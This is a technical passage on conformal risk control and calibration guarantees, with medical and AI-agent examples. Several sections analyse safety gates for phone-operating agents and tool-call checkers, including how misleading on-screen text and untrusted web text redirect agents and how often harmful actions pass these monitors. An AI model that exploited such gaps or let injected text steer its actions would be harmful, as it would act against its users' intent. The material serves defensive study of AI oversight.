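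With 59 examples and δ at 5%, the upper bound on the miss rate is just under 5% for zero misses, 7.8% for one, and 10.3% for two. For zero misses, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the sample-size formula solved for α.

The bound is valid for a threshold fixed in advance, but calibration means choosing the threshold after looking at the data. Trying many thresholds and keeping one that looks good usually requires a correction for the number of attempts. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) proved that no correction is needed when errors only increase or only decrease as the setting is raised. They wrote their method for models that return sets of possible answers. A *risk-controlling prediction set* is one whose expected loss is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Larger sets mean fewer errors, and lowering a checker's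 threshold has the same effect as enlarging the set.

The rule calculates an upper bound on the miss rate at every threshold. It then picks the highest threshold such that the bound is below α at that threshold and all lower ones.

The proof depends on only one threshold, however many there are. Let t be the threshold at which the true miss rate is exactly α. If the chosen threshold has a true miss rate above α, it must be higher than t. The rule can choose such a threshold only if the upper bound at t is below α, the true miss rate there. A valid upper bound falls below the true rate with probability at most δ, so the chosen threshold has a true miss rate above α with probability at most δ.

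When each case is either missed or caught, this rule and the umbrella algorithm pick the same threshold, apart from borderline cases of exact equality, because both compare the same binomial probability with δ. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, had already derived this condition for split conformal prediction. A user can therefore get a high-confidence guarantee from ordinary split conformal software by entering a lower target. With 59 examples, a target of 1.7% sets the threshold at the lowest score, which limits the true miss rate to 5% with 95% confidence. Vovk also traces the result to the theory of tolerance regions, which statisticians developed in the 1940s to find ranges that contain a stated share of a population.

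Using the exact binomial probability can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Vovk also gives a simpler version, as do Bates and colleagues, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. This version subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the target. With α and δ at 5%, the reduced target is not above zero until n reaches 600, about ten times the 59 examples that the exact calculation requires. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact bound whenever each case is either a miss or a catch. Their rule also works for partial misses, with a different upper bound.

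### Which guarantee to ask for

The average guarantee is the right one when the harm depends on the total number of misses across many separate calibrations. Suppose a manufacturer sells fire detectors to 500 sites and each site calibrates on its own images. Some sites will set their thresholds too high and others lower than necessary, but the overall miss rate will be close to the target. Requiring high confidence at each site would add false alarms everywhere to prevent excess misses that mostly average out across sites. The same applies to a team that recalibrates every week with fresh examples.

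A single threshold that will decide many cases calls for a high-confidence guarantee. If a fire service uses the same setting on all its cameras, there are no other calibrations to make up for a bad one. A maximum miss rate set by a regulator or contract also calls for this guarantee. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) calls it a "calibration-conditional certificate" because it concerns the risk after calibration. It doesn't limit how high the miss rate can be in the remaining fraction δ of calibration draws.

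The high-confidence guarantee also relies on a stronger assumption, because the binomial calculation requires independent examples, while the rank argument requires only exchangeability. Images from fixed cameras can easily violate independence. Sandireddy noticed that two of the images YOLOv8n missed were near-duplicates. If 59 images came from six fires, about ten frames each, they would carry much less information than images of 59 separate fires, and the 95% confidence would be unjustified. Tong and colleagues list dependent data as a problem their algorithm does not yet handle.

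### An objection from medicine

Advocates of conformal prediction often stress that its guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this can give doctors a false sense of safety. They object that the average guarantee describes what happens if someone keeps recalibrating with fresh data, which few clinics could do. A clinic typically calibrates a model once and then uses it on many patients.

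They demonstrated the problem with microscope images of colon tissue. A model returned a set of possible tissue types for each image, and 90% of these sets were meant to contain the correct type. With calibration sets of only 10 images, average coverage was above 90%, consistent with the theory, but 19% of the calibration sets led to coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared when the calibration sets contained 200 images.

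The experiment agrees with the theory. With 10 examples and a 10% error target, k is 1, and the Beta distribution gives a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, that the true error rate exceeds 15%. With 50 examples the probability is 11%, and with 200 it is below 2%. The objection is therefore to how people interpret the average guarantee, and it is correct on that point, because a guarantee from 10 examples can be valid and still leave much uncertainty about the error rate of the threshold that a clinic will use.

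Larger calibration sets are one answer. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new proofs that split conformal methods come close to the desired coverage with high probability for the particular calibration set used. High-confidence rules, such as Learn-then-Test and risk-controlling prediction sets, are another answer, and Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that their own arguments do not generally apply to these rules. They also discuss Vovk's guarantee but consider it useful only with very large calibration sets.

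That last judgement seems too harsh. With 200 examples, a limit of 10% and 95% confidence, the exact rule allows 12 errors in the calibration set, compared with 19 under the average rule. The true error rate then averages 6.5%, so the model has to return somewhat larger sets of answers than a 10% error rate would require. Many clinics could accept that for a common condition.

The objection holds for rare conditions. If a model makes no errors on ten examples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below 26%. Engineers face the same shortage when they need error limits for one small region of an aircraft, where they may have only a few data points. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) developed a guarantee that describes the coverage of a single calibrated model and approaches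 the standard guarantee as the data grow. Users can see from it how uncertain the coverage is, but only more examples or stronger assumptions can reduce that uncertainty.

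## Tumour images and phone-operating agents: what the guaranteed rate is a fraction of

Conformal risk control can limit partial misses, such as the share of a tumour that a program fails to outline. The same theorem can also limit harm as a share of everything a system does, but this is a much weaker guarantee than limiting the share of harmful cases that get through. The two rates can differ widely, as they do for a safety gate on phone-operating agents.

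### Counting a partly missed tumour

Angelopoulos and colleagues first applied the method to colonoscopy images of polyps, growths in the gut that can turn into cancer. A model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the program marks every pixel at or above a threshold probability. The loss for an image is the share of the polyp's pixels that the program leaves unmarked. If a polyp covers 2,000 pixels and the program marks 1,700 of them, the loss is 15%.

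This loss makes sense only for images that contain a polyp, so a bound on it is class-conditional. It also gives every image the same weight, whatever the size of the polyp. Suppose the program finds all of a polyp that covers 9,900 pixels and none of another that covers 100. The average loss over the two images is 50%, whereas pooling the pixels would give a loss of 1% and hide the fact that the program missed one patient's polyp entirely.

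### The theorem and its proof

Let Lᵢ(t) be the loss on calibration case i at threshold t, and let B be the largest loss possible. Conformal risk control uses the highest threshold at which

[L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

If no threshold satisfies this, the method uses the lowest one. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α, under four conditions:

- The calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable.
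- No loss is greater than B.
- Raising the threshold never reduces the loss on any case.
- At the lowest threshold, the loss on every case is at most α.

The polyp loss meets the last three conditions. It can't exceed 1, a higher threshold can only leave more of the polyp unmarked, and a threshold of zero marks the whole image, so it misses nothing. The loss also meets a technical condition on where it may jump, because the program marks pixels that score exactly at the threshold.

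Like the proof for the quadcopters, this proof compares the real procedure with an imaginary one. If we knew the loss on the new case at every threshold, we could choose the highest threshold, t*, at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. The order of the n + 1 cases doesn't affect t*, and exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to be any of them. The new case's expected loss at t* is therefore the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α.

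We don't know the new loss, so the method uses the worst possible value, B. That makes the inequality harder to satisfy, so the chosen threshold can't be higher than t*. Because lowering the threshold never increases a loss, the expected loss on the new case is still at most α.

With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the inequality gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. If all the calibration cases are unsafe, the sum of the losses is the number of misses and B is 1, so the inequality limits the misses to α(n + 1) − 1. If k is α(n + 1) rounded down, the limit is k − 1 misses, and the highest threshold within that limit is the k-th lowest score. This rule set the threshold for the driver warning system.

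The minimum number of examples also carries over, with B in place of 1. The method has to use the lowest threshold if n is less than B/α − 1. For a loss on a severity scale from 0 to 10, keeping the average at or below 0.5 takes at least 19 cases.

### What the average hides in polyp images

Angelopoulos and colleagues pooled polyp images from five public collections and segmented them with PraNet, an existing model. In each of 1,000 trials, they chose a threshold using 1,000 images and measured the loss on the other 781. With a target of 10%, the average loss was 9.87%. This is close to the limit, since the theorem guarantees an expected loss of at most 10%. A companion result guarantees at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or 9.8%, if the losses are independent and rarely jump at the same threshold. The loss in individual trials had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many trials somewhat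 exceeded the target.

Differences between images were far larger. With 1,000 images and a 10% target, the inequality allows the losses to total at most 99.1. The program could reach about that total by missing roughly a tenth of every polyp, or by missing 99 polyps completely and outlining the other 901 perfectly. Both outcomes satisfy the same guarantee but have different consequences for patients.

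Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, tested which pattern is closer to the truth, using the same model, similar images and a 10% target. On average the program found 90% of a polyp, as intended, but the standard deviation across images was 25 percentage points. If the program had missed one polyp in ten completely and found all the rest, the standard deviation would have been 30 points. Most of the loss must therefore have come from a minority of polyps that the program missed badly.

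Their remedy lets the cut-off differ between images. For each image, the program marks the most probable pixels until they make up a set share of the total probability the model assigned, and calibration determines that share. After correcting the model's probabilities and calibrating separately for images with different totals, Luo and Zhou reduced the standard deviation to 16 points. *ReCIRC* (2026) also adapts to the input, using estimates of how the loss varies with the threshold. Its average guarantee holds even if those estimates are poor, but the loss for particular kinds of input gets close to the target only if they are good.

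Another option is to limit the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to do this in *Conformal Risk Training*. They tested it on financial losses from operating a battery rather than on polyps, but a limit of this kind would address the problem that Luo and Zhou found.

### Training the model with its threshold in mind

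A threshold can satisfy the miss-rate guarantee and still produce a useless outline. When Yeh and colleagues calibrated PraNet for a 1% miss rate, it marked as much as 80% of the healthy pixels as polyp. Ordinary fine-tuning on polyp images before calibration did not solve the problem. The usual training objective rewards accurate probabilities at every pixel, but the number of false alarms at a strict miss-rate target depends heavily on the few polyp pixels that score lowest.

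Their method includes calibration in training. It splits each small batch of training images into two halves and applies conformal risk control to one half to get a temporary threshold. It then measures the false positives this threshold produces in the other half and adjusts the model to reduce them. The adjustment requires calculating how the threshold would move if the model changed slightly. This is simple because the threshold equals the score of one particular polyp pixel, so the two move together.

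Compared with models calibrated only after training, the method cut false positives by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the target miss rate. Miss rates stayed at the target for all the models. The temporary thresholds come with no guarantee, so the developer still has to choose the final one using fresh calibration images.

### A gate for phone actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to software agents that operate a phone. Such an agent looks at the screen and taps, types or swipes to carry out a request. A wrong tap can send money or share a private document, and the user may not be able to undo it. CORA leaves the agent unchanged and decides whether to allow each action before the agent takes it.

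A checker called the Guardian scores the proposed action. It is a vision-language model with a small added component that turns the model's internal state into a score between 0 and 1. Its input includes the user's request, the current screen, recent history and the exact action. The exact action is needed because tapping "Cancel" and tapping "Confirm transfer" on the same screen carry different risks. The Guardian treats text on the screen as evidence and never as a change to the request, which makes it harder for a malicious message to redirect the agent.

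If the score is below the threshold, the phone executes the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the risk and chooses whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider.

To set the threshold, Feng and colleagues define a loss that is 1 if an action is harmful and the gate executes it, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only let more harmful actions through, so it never lowers the loss. The calibration set contains n actions, both safe and harmful. CORA uses the highest threshold at which the number of harmful actions executed, plus one, is at most α(n + 1). If a new action is exchangeable with the calibration actions, the probability that it is harmful and the gate executes it is then at most α.

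In one experiment with a 5% target, the gate executed 967 of 1,075 held-out actions. Of those executed, 26 were harmful, which is 2.4% of all 1,075 actions. The rule normally gives a rate just under its target, so a rate this low suggests that many scores were tied or that the calibration actions differed from the held-out ones.

The complete system did worse than the gate alone. In a test that included the Diagnostician's decisions at the same threshold, the phone executed 1,003 of the 1,075 actions. Of those executed, 61 were harmful, which is 5.7% of all 1,075 actions and above the target. If the gate made the same decisions in both tests, 35 of the 36 actions that the Diagnostician let through were harmful. The theorem covered only the actions that the Guardian passed, and nothing limited the harm from actions that went ahead later.

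Feng and colleagues could have calibrated the complete system by counting every harmful action the phone executed. That loss also moves in one direction as the threshold changes, as long as the Diagnostician's decision on an action doesn't depend on the threshold. But lowering the threshold can't stop a harmful action that the Diagnostician would approve, so if it approves too many, no threshold will keep the rate low enough. In this experiment, though, the complete system stayed within 5% at thresholds up to 0.8.

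### Results on the phone benchmark

Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. In a third of the harmful tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In another third, the screen shows text meant to mislead the agent, and in the rest the agent makes a dangerous mistake while carrying out an innocent request. Each step has a label for whether the action is harmful.

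On the harmful tasks, CORA executed harmful actions in 4.4% of all steps, compared with 3.6% for AutoGLM, a phone agent, without any gate. Feng and colleagues point instead to the share of steps executed, which was 80% with CORA and 44% with AutoGLM alone. They call this the "goal achievement rate", but it doesn't show whether the agent completed its task. CORA was also much better at choosing the right response to a harmful action. It called on the Diagnostician in 19% of steps in the harmful tasks and 0.4% in the harmless ones.

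Some of the published figures can't be right. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the benchmark table lists harmful executed actions as 0.40% of all steps but 0.34% of executed steps. Executed steps are a subset of all steps, so the second percentage can't be smaller than the first. Two other rows have the same problem, so small differences between the systems deserve little weight. An automatic judge also supplied labels during testing. For two of the three kinds of task, the judge was instructed to answer "no" when the evidence was insufficient, which would tend to make harm look rarer than it was.

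The theorem doesn't cover this benchmark either. People wrote its tasks separately from the data that Feng and colleagues used for calibration, so the two sets are not exchangeable. They propose giving more weight to calibration actions from commonly used apps, but don't claim that this fully restores the guarantee. Steps in the same task also depend on one another. Feng and colleagues kept each task in a single split, which prevents leaks between training and testing but doesn't make the steps exchangeable.

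### Three rates from one gate

Feng and colleagues write that a user who sets α to 1% can ensure that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". That describes harm as a share of the actions the phone executes on its own, but the loss they calibrate measures it as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including those the gate stops.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. A gate executes 100 of the harmful actions and 9,400 of the safe ones. The table compares this example with CORA's gate in the experiment on 1,075 actions. The numerator in each row is the number of harmful actions the gate executes.

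| Rate | Denominator | Example | CORA's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall harm rate | All proposed actions | 100/10,000 = 1% | 26/1,075 = 2.4% |
| Miss rate | Harmful proposed actions | 100/200 = 50% | At most 26/95 = 27% |
| Harm among executed actions | Executed actions | 100/9,500 = 1.05% | 26/967 = 2.7% |

The example meets a 1% limit on the overall harm rate even though half of the harmful actions get through. If 0.8% of the proposed actions were harmful, the agent would meet the limit without a gate.

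Only an upper limit on CORA's miss rate can be calculated, because Feng and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,075 actions were harmful. At least 95 must have been, since a version of the system that used simple written rules instead of the Diagnostician executed 95 harmful actions. The gate missed 26. If there were exactly 95 harmful actions, a 5% limit on the miss rate would have allowed three misses in a calibration set of that size.

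CORA's guarantee is a *pooled guarantee*, which counts safe and harmful cases in the same denominator. The guarantees for the driver warnings and the fire alarm are class-conditional. The overall harm rate equals the miss rate multiplied by the share of proposed actions that are harmful, so we learn little about the checker from a pooled limit unless we know how common harmful actions are.

The two kinds of guarantee also respond differently when that share changes. When Feng and colleagues combined their harmful and harmless tasks with equal weight, CORA's overall harm rate fell from 4.37% to 2.19% because the harmless tasks doubled the denominator, with no improvement in the gate. In use, the overall rate can also rise. If an attack raised the share of harmful actions in the example from 2% to 10%, and the gate still missed half of them, the overall harm rate would rise from 1% to 5%. A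 limit on the miss rate would still hold, provided that the new harmful actions resembled those in the calibration set.

A developer can easily make CORA's rule class-conditional by removing the safe actions from the calibration set and applying the same rule to the harmful ones. Lowering the pooled rule's target can have much the same effect, but only if the developer knows how common harmful actions are. If 2% of actions are harmful, holding the miss rate to 5% requires a pooled target of 0.1%, which takes at least 999 calibration actions. About 20 of those would be harmful, and the class-conditional rule needs 19 harmful examples for the same limit, so including safe actions doesn't reduce the number of harmful ones the developer has to collect.

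### Which rate supports which claim

The overall harm rate is useful for estimating the total amount of harm. If a company's agents propose a million actions a day, it can multiply the rate by a million to get the expected number of harmful actions its gate will execute each day. The company can use this estimate for planning or insurance as long as the mix of requests stays about the same. But the rate can also be low because the agents propose few harmful actions, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributes.

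A claim that the gate stops dangerous actions should be supported by its miss rate. The miss rate is the right measure when harmful actions come from attackers, whose numbers nobody can predict, or when a single harmful action could be catastrophic. On MobileRisk, an existing safety benchmark for phone agents, CORA caught 76% of the risky cases and missed 24%, and it raised false alarms on 54% of the safe ones. These figures are less favourable to the checker than an overall harm rate of a few per cent.

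A user deciding how far to trust what the agent has already done needs to know what fraction of the executed actions were harmful. This fraction can be high even when the gate misses few harmful actions. Suppose a very cautious gate allows only 10 of the 200 harmful actions and 190 of the 9,800 safe ones. Its miss rate is 5% and its overall harm rate is 0.1%, but 5% of the executed actions are harmful because the gate has blocked nearly all the safe ones.

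### Why harm among executed actions is harder to limit

Conformal risk control can't be applied directly to the share of executed actions that are harmful, because this share can go up or down as the threshold rises. Suppose five actions, in order of increasing score, are safe, harmful, safe, safe and harmful. Raising the threshold lets them through one at a time, and the harmful share goes from 0% to 50%, then 33%, 25% and finally 40%.

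*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) treats the equivalent problem for a classifier that may decline to answer, by turning the share into an average over all cases. For a limit of 10%, each harmful action that the gate executes counts as +0.9, each safe action it executes as −0.1, and each action it stops as zero. The limit holds if the average is zero or less, so nine safe actions offset one harmful action. This average has a fixed denominator, but lowering the threshold can stop a safe action and so raise its loss from −0.1 to zero. The proof of conformal risk control doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a lower threshold never increases any case's loss. The share of marked pixels that lie outside a polyp has the same problem, so limiting it takes other methods, such as Learn-then-Test or the one in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone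 Losses* (2026).

The changing denominator also affects how much data a guarantee needs. A strict gate may accept only a small part of the calibration set, leaving few cases to estimate the rate from. The certificate in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore requires a minimum share of accepted cases, which also rules out a system that meets its limit by accepting almost nothing.

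Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, put a high-confidence limit on harm among executed actions for a simulated agent that uses software tools. They count each failed action by its severity, from 0 to 1, and compare 20 candidate thresholds. For each one, they calculate the average harm among the calibration actions that the gate would execute directly and add an allowance for sampling error:

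√(ln(K/δ) / (2m))

Here K is the number of thresholds and m is the number of calibration actions executed. A threshold qualifies if the total is within the limit. Because actions in the same task depend on one another, Zhang and colleagues took only one action from each of 40,000 simulated tasks.

The allowance was larger than the harm itself. Before this rule restricted the gate, the true average harm among the executed actions was 0.48%. With δ at 10%, the allowance was about one percentage point, so the lowest limit the method could certify was 1.4%. Halving the allowance would take four times as many tasks.

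## Surgical videos and tool-call fields: when an overall bound hides a failing group

Even a class-conditional guarantee limits only the average miss rate over all unsafe cases. A checker can meet it and still miss far more than the limit allows in one group, as the fire detectors did with images that showed only smoke. A *group-conditional guarantee* limits the miss rate separately within each named group. In a study of surgical videos, the overall limit failed to protect the group on which experts disagreed.

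### A check before the first clip

In keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder, the most feared mistake is injuring the bile duct, usually after misidentifying the anatomy. Guidelines therefore recommend that surgeons establish the *critical view of safety* before they clip anything. This means clearing fat and fibrous tissue from the area, freeing the lower third of the gallbladder, and seeing exactly two structures entering it. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) studies software that analyzes the video and either confirms this view or prompts the surgeon to check again.

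Here, an unsafe case is a video in which the surgeon did not achieve the view, and a miss is a false confirmation. The software confirms the view when scores are high, so its scores must be reversed to fit the convention that high means suspicious. After the reversal, it confirms the view if the score stays below the threshold for three seconds in a row.

The data were 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries, each covering the 90 seconds before the first clip. Three experts from a pool of twenty rated each video. A video counted as sufficient if a majority marked each of the three criteria. Of the 700 videos used for development, 495 were insufficient. In 135 of these, one of the three experts had marked all the criteria. Xiang and colleagues call these *disputed* and the other 360 *clear*.

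They calibrated three scorers by split conformal prediction with a target of 10%. The frame scorer is an image model fine-tuned to recognise the criteria in single frames. The temporal scorer also uses what came earlier in the video, and the frozen scorer uses an image model without fine-tuning. The false-confirmation rates on held-out development videos were these:

| Scorer | All insufficient videos | Disputed | Clear |
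|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 10.1% | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| Frame | 9.9% | 20.7% | 5.8% |
| Temporal | 10.1% | 20.7% | 6.1% |

The researchers then fixed their thresholds and tested them once on the 300 remaining videos. The frame scorer confirmed 25 of the 238 insufficient videos (10.5%), including 8 of the 39 disputed ones (21%). With so few disputed videos, the true rate for that group could be from 9% to 37%. In five of the eight, most of the experts had not seen exactly two structures entering the gallbladder, the criterion most directly tied to misidentification.

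Confirming a disputed video may not always be an error, since three other experts might have accepted it. Using a statistical model of the votes, Xiang and colleagues estimated that, for a scorer about as accurate as theirs, a new panel would reject 57% of the disputed videos that the software confirms. Most of these confirmations would therefore still be errors by the new panel's standard, but a large minority would not.

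### Why a stricter average did not help

A scorer that has learned what experts look for will give a disputed video a lower suspicion score than a clearly insufficient one, because some experts would accept it. The threshold lets through the tenth of insufficient videos with the lowest scores, so disputed videos are over-represented among them.

A better scorer can raise the false-confirmation rate among disputed videos. Disputed videos are 27% of the insufficient ones, so an overall rate of 10% with 6% among clear videos implies 21% among disputed ones. If a new scorer halves the rate among clear videos and the developer recalibrates to an overall rate of 10%, the rate among disputed videos rises to 29%. Xiang and colleagues prove more generally that, among all rules with the same overall false-confirmation rate, the rule that confirms the largest share of sufficient videos also confirms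 the largest share of disputed ones. Their proof assumes that each panel is a random draw from a larger pool of experts.

The evidence that real scorers follow this pattern is weaker. Across 11 development scorers, accuracy and disputed false confirmations had a rank correlation of 0.89, but the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, the less accurate temporal scorer confirmed 12 disputed videos, while the more accurate frame scorer confirmed 8.

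A high-confidence bound on the overall rate barely changed the result. For the frame scorer, it lowered the overall rate to 8.1% and the disputed rate to 17.8%. The bound protects against an unlucky calibration set, but the higher rate among disputed videos comes from a real difference between groups and would remain with unlimited data.

The researchers also tried counting each false confirmation on a disputed video 5 or 11 times as heavily as one on a clear video, but the false confirmation rate among disputed videos was still 16% to 19%. In a weighted average, a low rate among clear videos can still offset a high one among disputed videos.

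### One threshold that meets every limit

Xiang and colleagues succeeded by applying the binomial test behind the umbrella algorithm to each group separately. They set both α and δ to 10% and accepted a threshold only if it passed the test in every group. The groups were the disputed videos, all insufficient videos together, and the insufficient videos from each of six camera vendors or countries. For the 135 disputed videos, the test allows 8 false confirmations, whereas an average guarantee allows 12. The researchers also limited confirmations given before the view was visible.

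On the test videos, the frame scorer now confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos and 7 of the 238 insufficient ones. The upper 95% bound on the confirmation rate for disputed videos was 15%, so the test alone can't establish that the rate is below 10%.

Adding the disputed limit greatly lowered *timely sensitivity*, the share of sufficient videos that the software confirms, not counting confirmations that come too early. For the frame scorer on the development videos, it fell from 0.332 with only the overall limit to 0.107 with the disputed limit added, and the remaining limits did not lower it further. For the temporal scorer, it fell from 0.312 to 0.200 with the disputed limit and to 0.176 with all the limits.

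The loss is so large because the scorers barely separate disputed videos from sufficient ones. If we pick one video of each kind at random, the frame scorer gives the disputed one a higher suspicion score only 69% of the time. On the test set, it confirmed 6 of 62 sufficient videos on time, and 7 of its 15 confirmations were wrong. The guarantee doesn't limit the share of confirmations that are wrong.

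A less strict compromise is to guarantee each group's limit only on average. With the frame scorer, this rule also let through 2 of the 39 disputed test videos, and it confirmed 11 sufficient videos on time instead of 6. But when Xiang and colleagues repeated the calibration on resampled development data, its threshold broke at least one limit in 32% of the repetitions, compared with 1.6% for the high-confidence rule.

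### Recipients, credentials and message text

All the surgical videos had to share one threshold because nobody in an operating theatre knows whether three experts would disagree about a video. If the group is known when the checker decides, each group can have its own threshold. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* for AI agents that act through *tool calls*, which are commands with named fields. For example, a call that sends an email has fields for the recipient and the message. Text from a web page may reasonably influence the message but should never change the recipient.

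Their checker scores each field by how much more its value resembles untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. A field is *violated* if untrusted text has changed it against the user's intent. The researchers sort fields by role, such as targets (recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and content, and apply conformal risk control within each role.

To see why a single limit for all fields would not protect recipients, let p be the share of fields that are targets. Let V be the share of target fields that are violated and let through, and W the same share for all other fields. The overall rate is

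pV + (1 − p)W

which is at least pV. If we know only that the overall rate is at most a, then V can be as high as a/p, and it reaches that value when every violation is in a target field. To guarantee that V is at most α, the overall limit therefore has to be αp, the intended limit multiplied by the group's share.

Targets made up about 12% of the fields in the main experiments. An overall limit of 1% would therefore allow violations in 8% of target fields, and limiting violations among targets to 1% would require an overall limit of 0.12%. In a second benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the agent, an overall limit of 10% produced an overall violation rate of 2.9%, but every attacked target field got through.

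A method that uses only the scores and the overall rates cannot avoid this. Rahman and colleagues imagine two worlds with the same checker scores and the same number of violated fields. In one world the violated fields are all targets, and in the other they are all message text. The method must make the same decisions in both worlds. To be safe in the first, it has to keep the overall rate at αp even in the second, where no target is ever attacked.

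This argument doesn't apply to the surgical software, although it also uses one threshold for everything. Its developers knew which calibration videos were disputed, so they could measure the rate in that group and didn't have to assume the worst case.

With separate calibration and a 1% limit, violations among target fields averaged between 0.0% and 0.3% for six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are pooled, like CORA's, because they include fields that nobody attacked. Including those fields made little difference in the experiments, where attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of the target fields. For ordinary use, where attacks may be rare, Rahman and colleagues note that calibrating only on attacked fields limits the true miss rate.

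Protection again reduced the share of tasks the agents completed. Without any defence, they completed 35%. With role-by-role control, they completed 25% if the system replaced flagged values with trusted ones, and 10% if it rejected the whole call. These figures are estimates from recorded runs, in which an agent could not try another approach after a block.

### Calibrating each group separately

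*Mondrian conformal prediction* calibrates separately within groups that don't overlap. The groups can depend on the input, the true label or both. When the groups are the labels, the guarantee is class-conditional.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by looking at the positions of one group's members in the full sequence of cases. Shuffling the members among those positions reorders the full sequence, and exchangeability means that reordering changes no probabilities. The group's members are therefore exchangeable with one another, so the rank argument applies within the group.

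The sample size that matters is then the number of unsafe examples in the group. For a 5% limit, each group needs 19 for an average guarantee and 59 for a guarantee with 95% confidence. If the developer collects unsafe examples without regard to group, small groups require large totals:

| Group's share of unsafe cases | Total for 19 in the group, on average | Total for 59 in the group, on average |
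|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76 | 236 |
| 10% | 190 | 590 |
| 2% | 950 | 2,950 |

Credentials were too rare in the tool-call data to certify separately at 1%. That limit needs 99 examples, or 299 for 95% confidence, but each model's calibration set contained at most 22 credential fields, and all six models together had only about 91. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands and certified the pool at 1%. For GPT-4o, the pool held about 500 fields, at most 22 of them credentials, so by the formula above, the certificate rules out only credential violation rates above about 23%. No credential violations occurred in the tests, and the researchers describe credentials as "empirically controlled" and not individually certified.

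When a group has too few examples, the valid threshold flags everything in it. Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that this is unavoidable for any non-random rule that uses only the group's own examples, ignores their order and relies on no further assumptions about the data.

Some software avoids such a useless result by substituting the most extreme calibration score. A checker then uses the lowest unsafe score as its threshold, which gives a miss probability of 1/(n + 1). With four examples this is 20%, whatever target the user entered. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in forecasts for patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease, looking at those with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk. Ranges meant to contain the true values 90% of the time did so in 87% of these patients'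 visits when calibrated on everyone, but in only 56% when calibrated on this small group. The researchers restored coverage to 91% by reusing data across cross-validation folds and keeping each group's range at least as wide as the general one. The resulting ranges were 1.6 times as wide as the general ones.

### Groups that overlap or are unknown

A surgical video has both a vendor and a country, and it may also be disputed, so the groups overlap. We could make a separate cell for each combination, but ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 cells. At 19 unsafe examples per cell, that is more than 19,000 unsafe examples.

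A simpler solution is to calibrate a threshold for each group on all its members, then give every case the lowest threshold among the groups it belongs to. Each group's guarantee still holds because lowering a threshold never adds misses. Aldirawi and Guo extend this argument to partial losses. They also point out that limits on overlapping groups don't automatically limit the overall rate, so a developer who wants an overall limit should include all cases as one more group, as Xiang and colleagues did.

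The strictest threshold can be far more cautious than any one group needs. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) instead fits the threshold to all the groups together, with an adjustment for each group a case belongs to. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers overlapping groups that depend on the true label as well as the input.

These methods work only if a case's groups are known when the decision is made. That may require sensitive information about a person or, as with disputed videos, information that doesn't exist yet. Xiang and colleagues tried predicting the group instead. They trained a model to predict expert disagreement and used a stricter threshold for videos where the model predicted it. The predictions were poor, and the software confirmed fewer sufficient videos than with a single protected threshold.

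A single threshold avoids this difficulty but treats every group with the caution that the hardest one needs. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) instead learn which cases behave alike and calibrate each case mainly on similar ones. This reduced the differences between groups in their experiments, but they prove only the usual guarantee for the population as a whole.

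### Why no method can protect every individual input

A guarantee for each individual input would be better still, with no need to choose groups. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that this is impossible without assumptions about the data if inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input ever recurs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) concludes that such a guarantee can't be achieved "in any meaningful sense".

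The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues can be adapted to a checker. Suppose a calibration method guarantees, for every possible source of data, that the checker passes an unsafe case with probability at most 5%, whatever the input. For any input x, even an obviously safe one, there could be a second source that is almost identical to the real one but produces x, labelled unsafe, with a tiny probability ε. The guarantee also covers this second source, so under it the checker must flag x with probability at least 95%.

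A calibration set of n examples from the second source contains the added case with probability at most nε. Without it, the data look exactly like data from the real source. The checker must therefore flag x with probability at least 95% − nε under the real source too. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, this probability is at least 95%. This holds for every x, so the checker must flag safe inputs at least as often as if it flagged 95% of cases at random.

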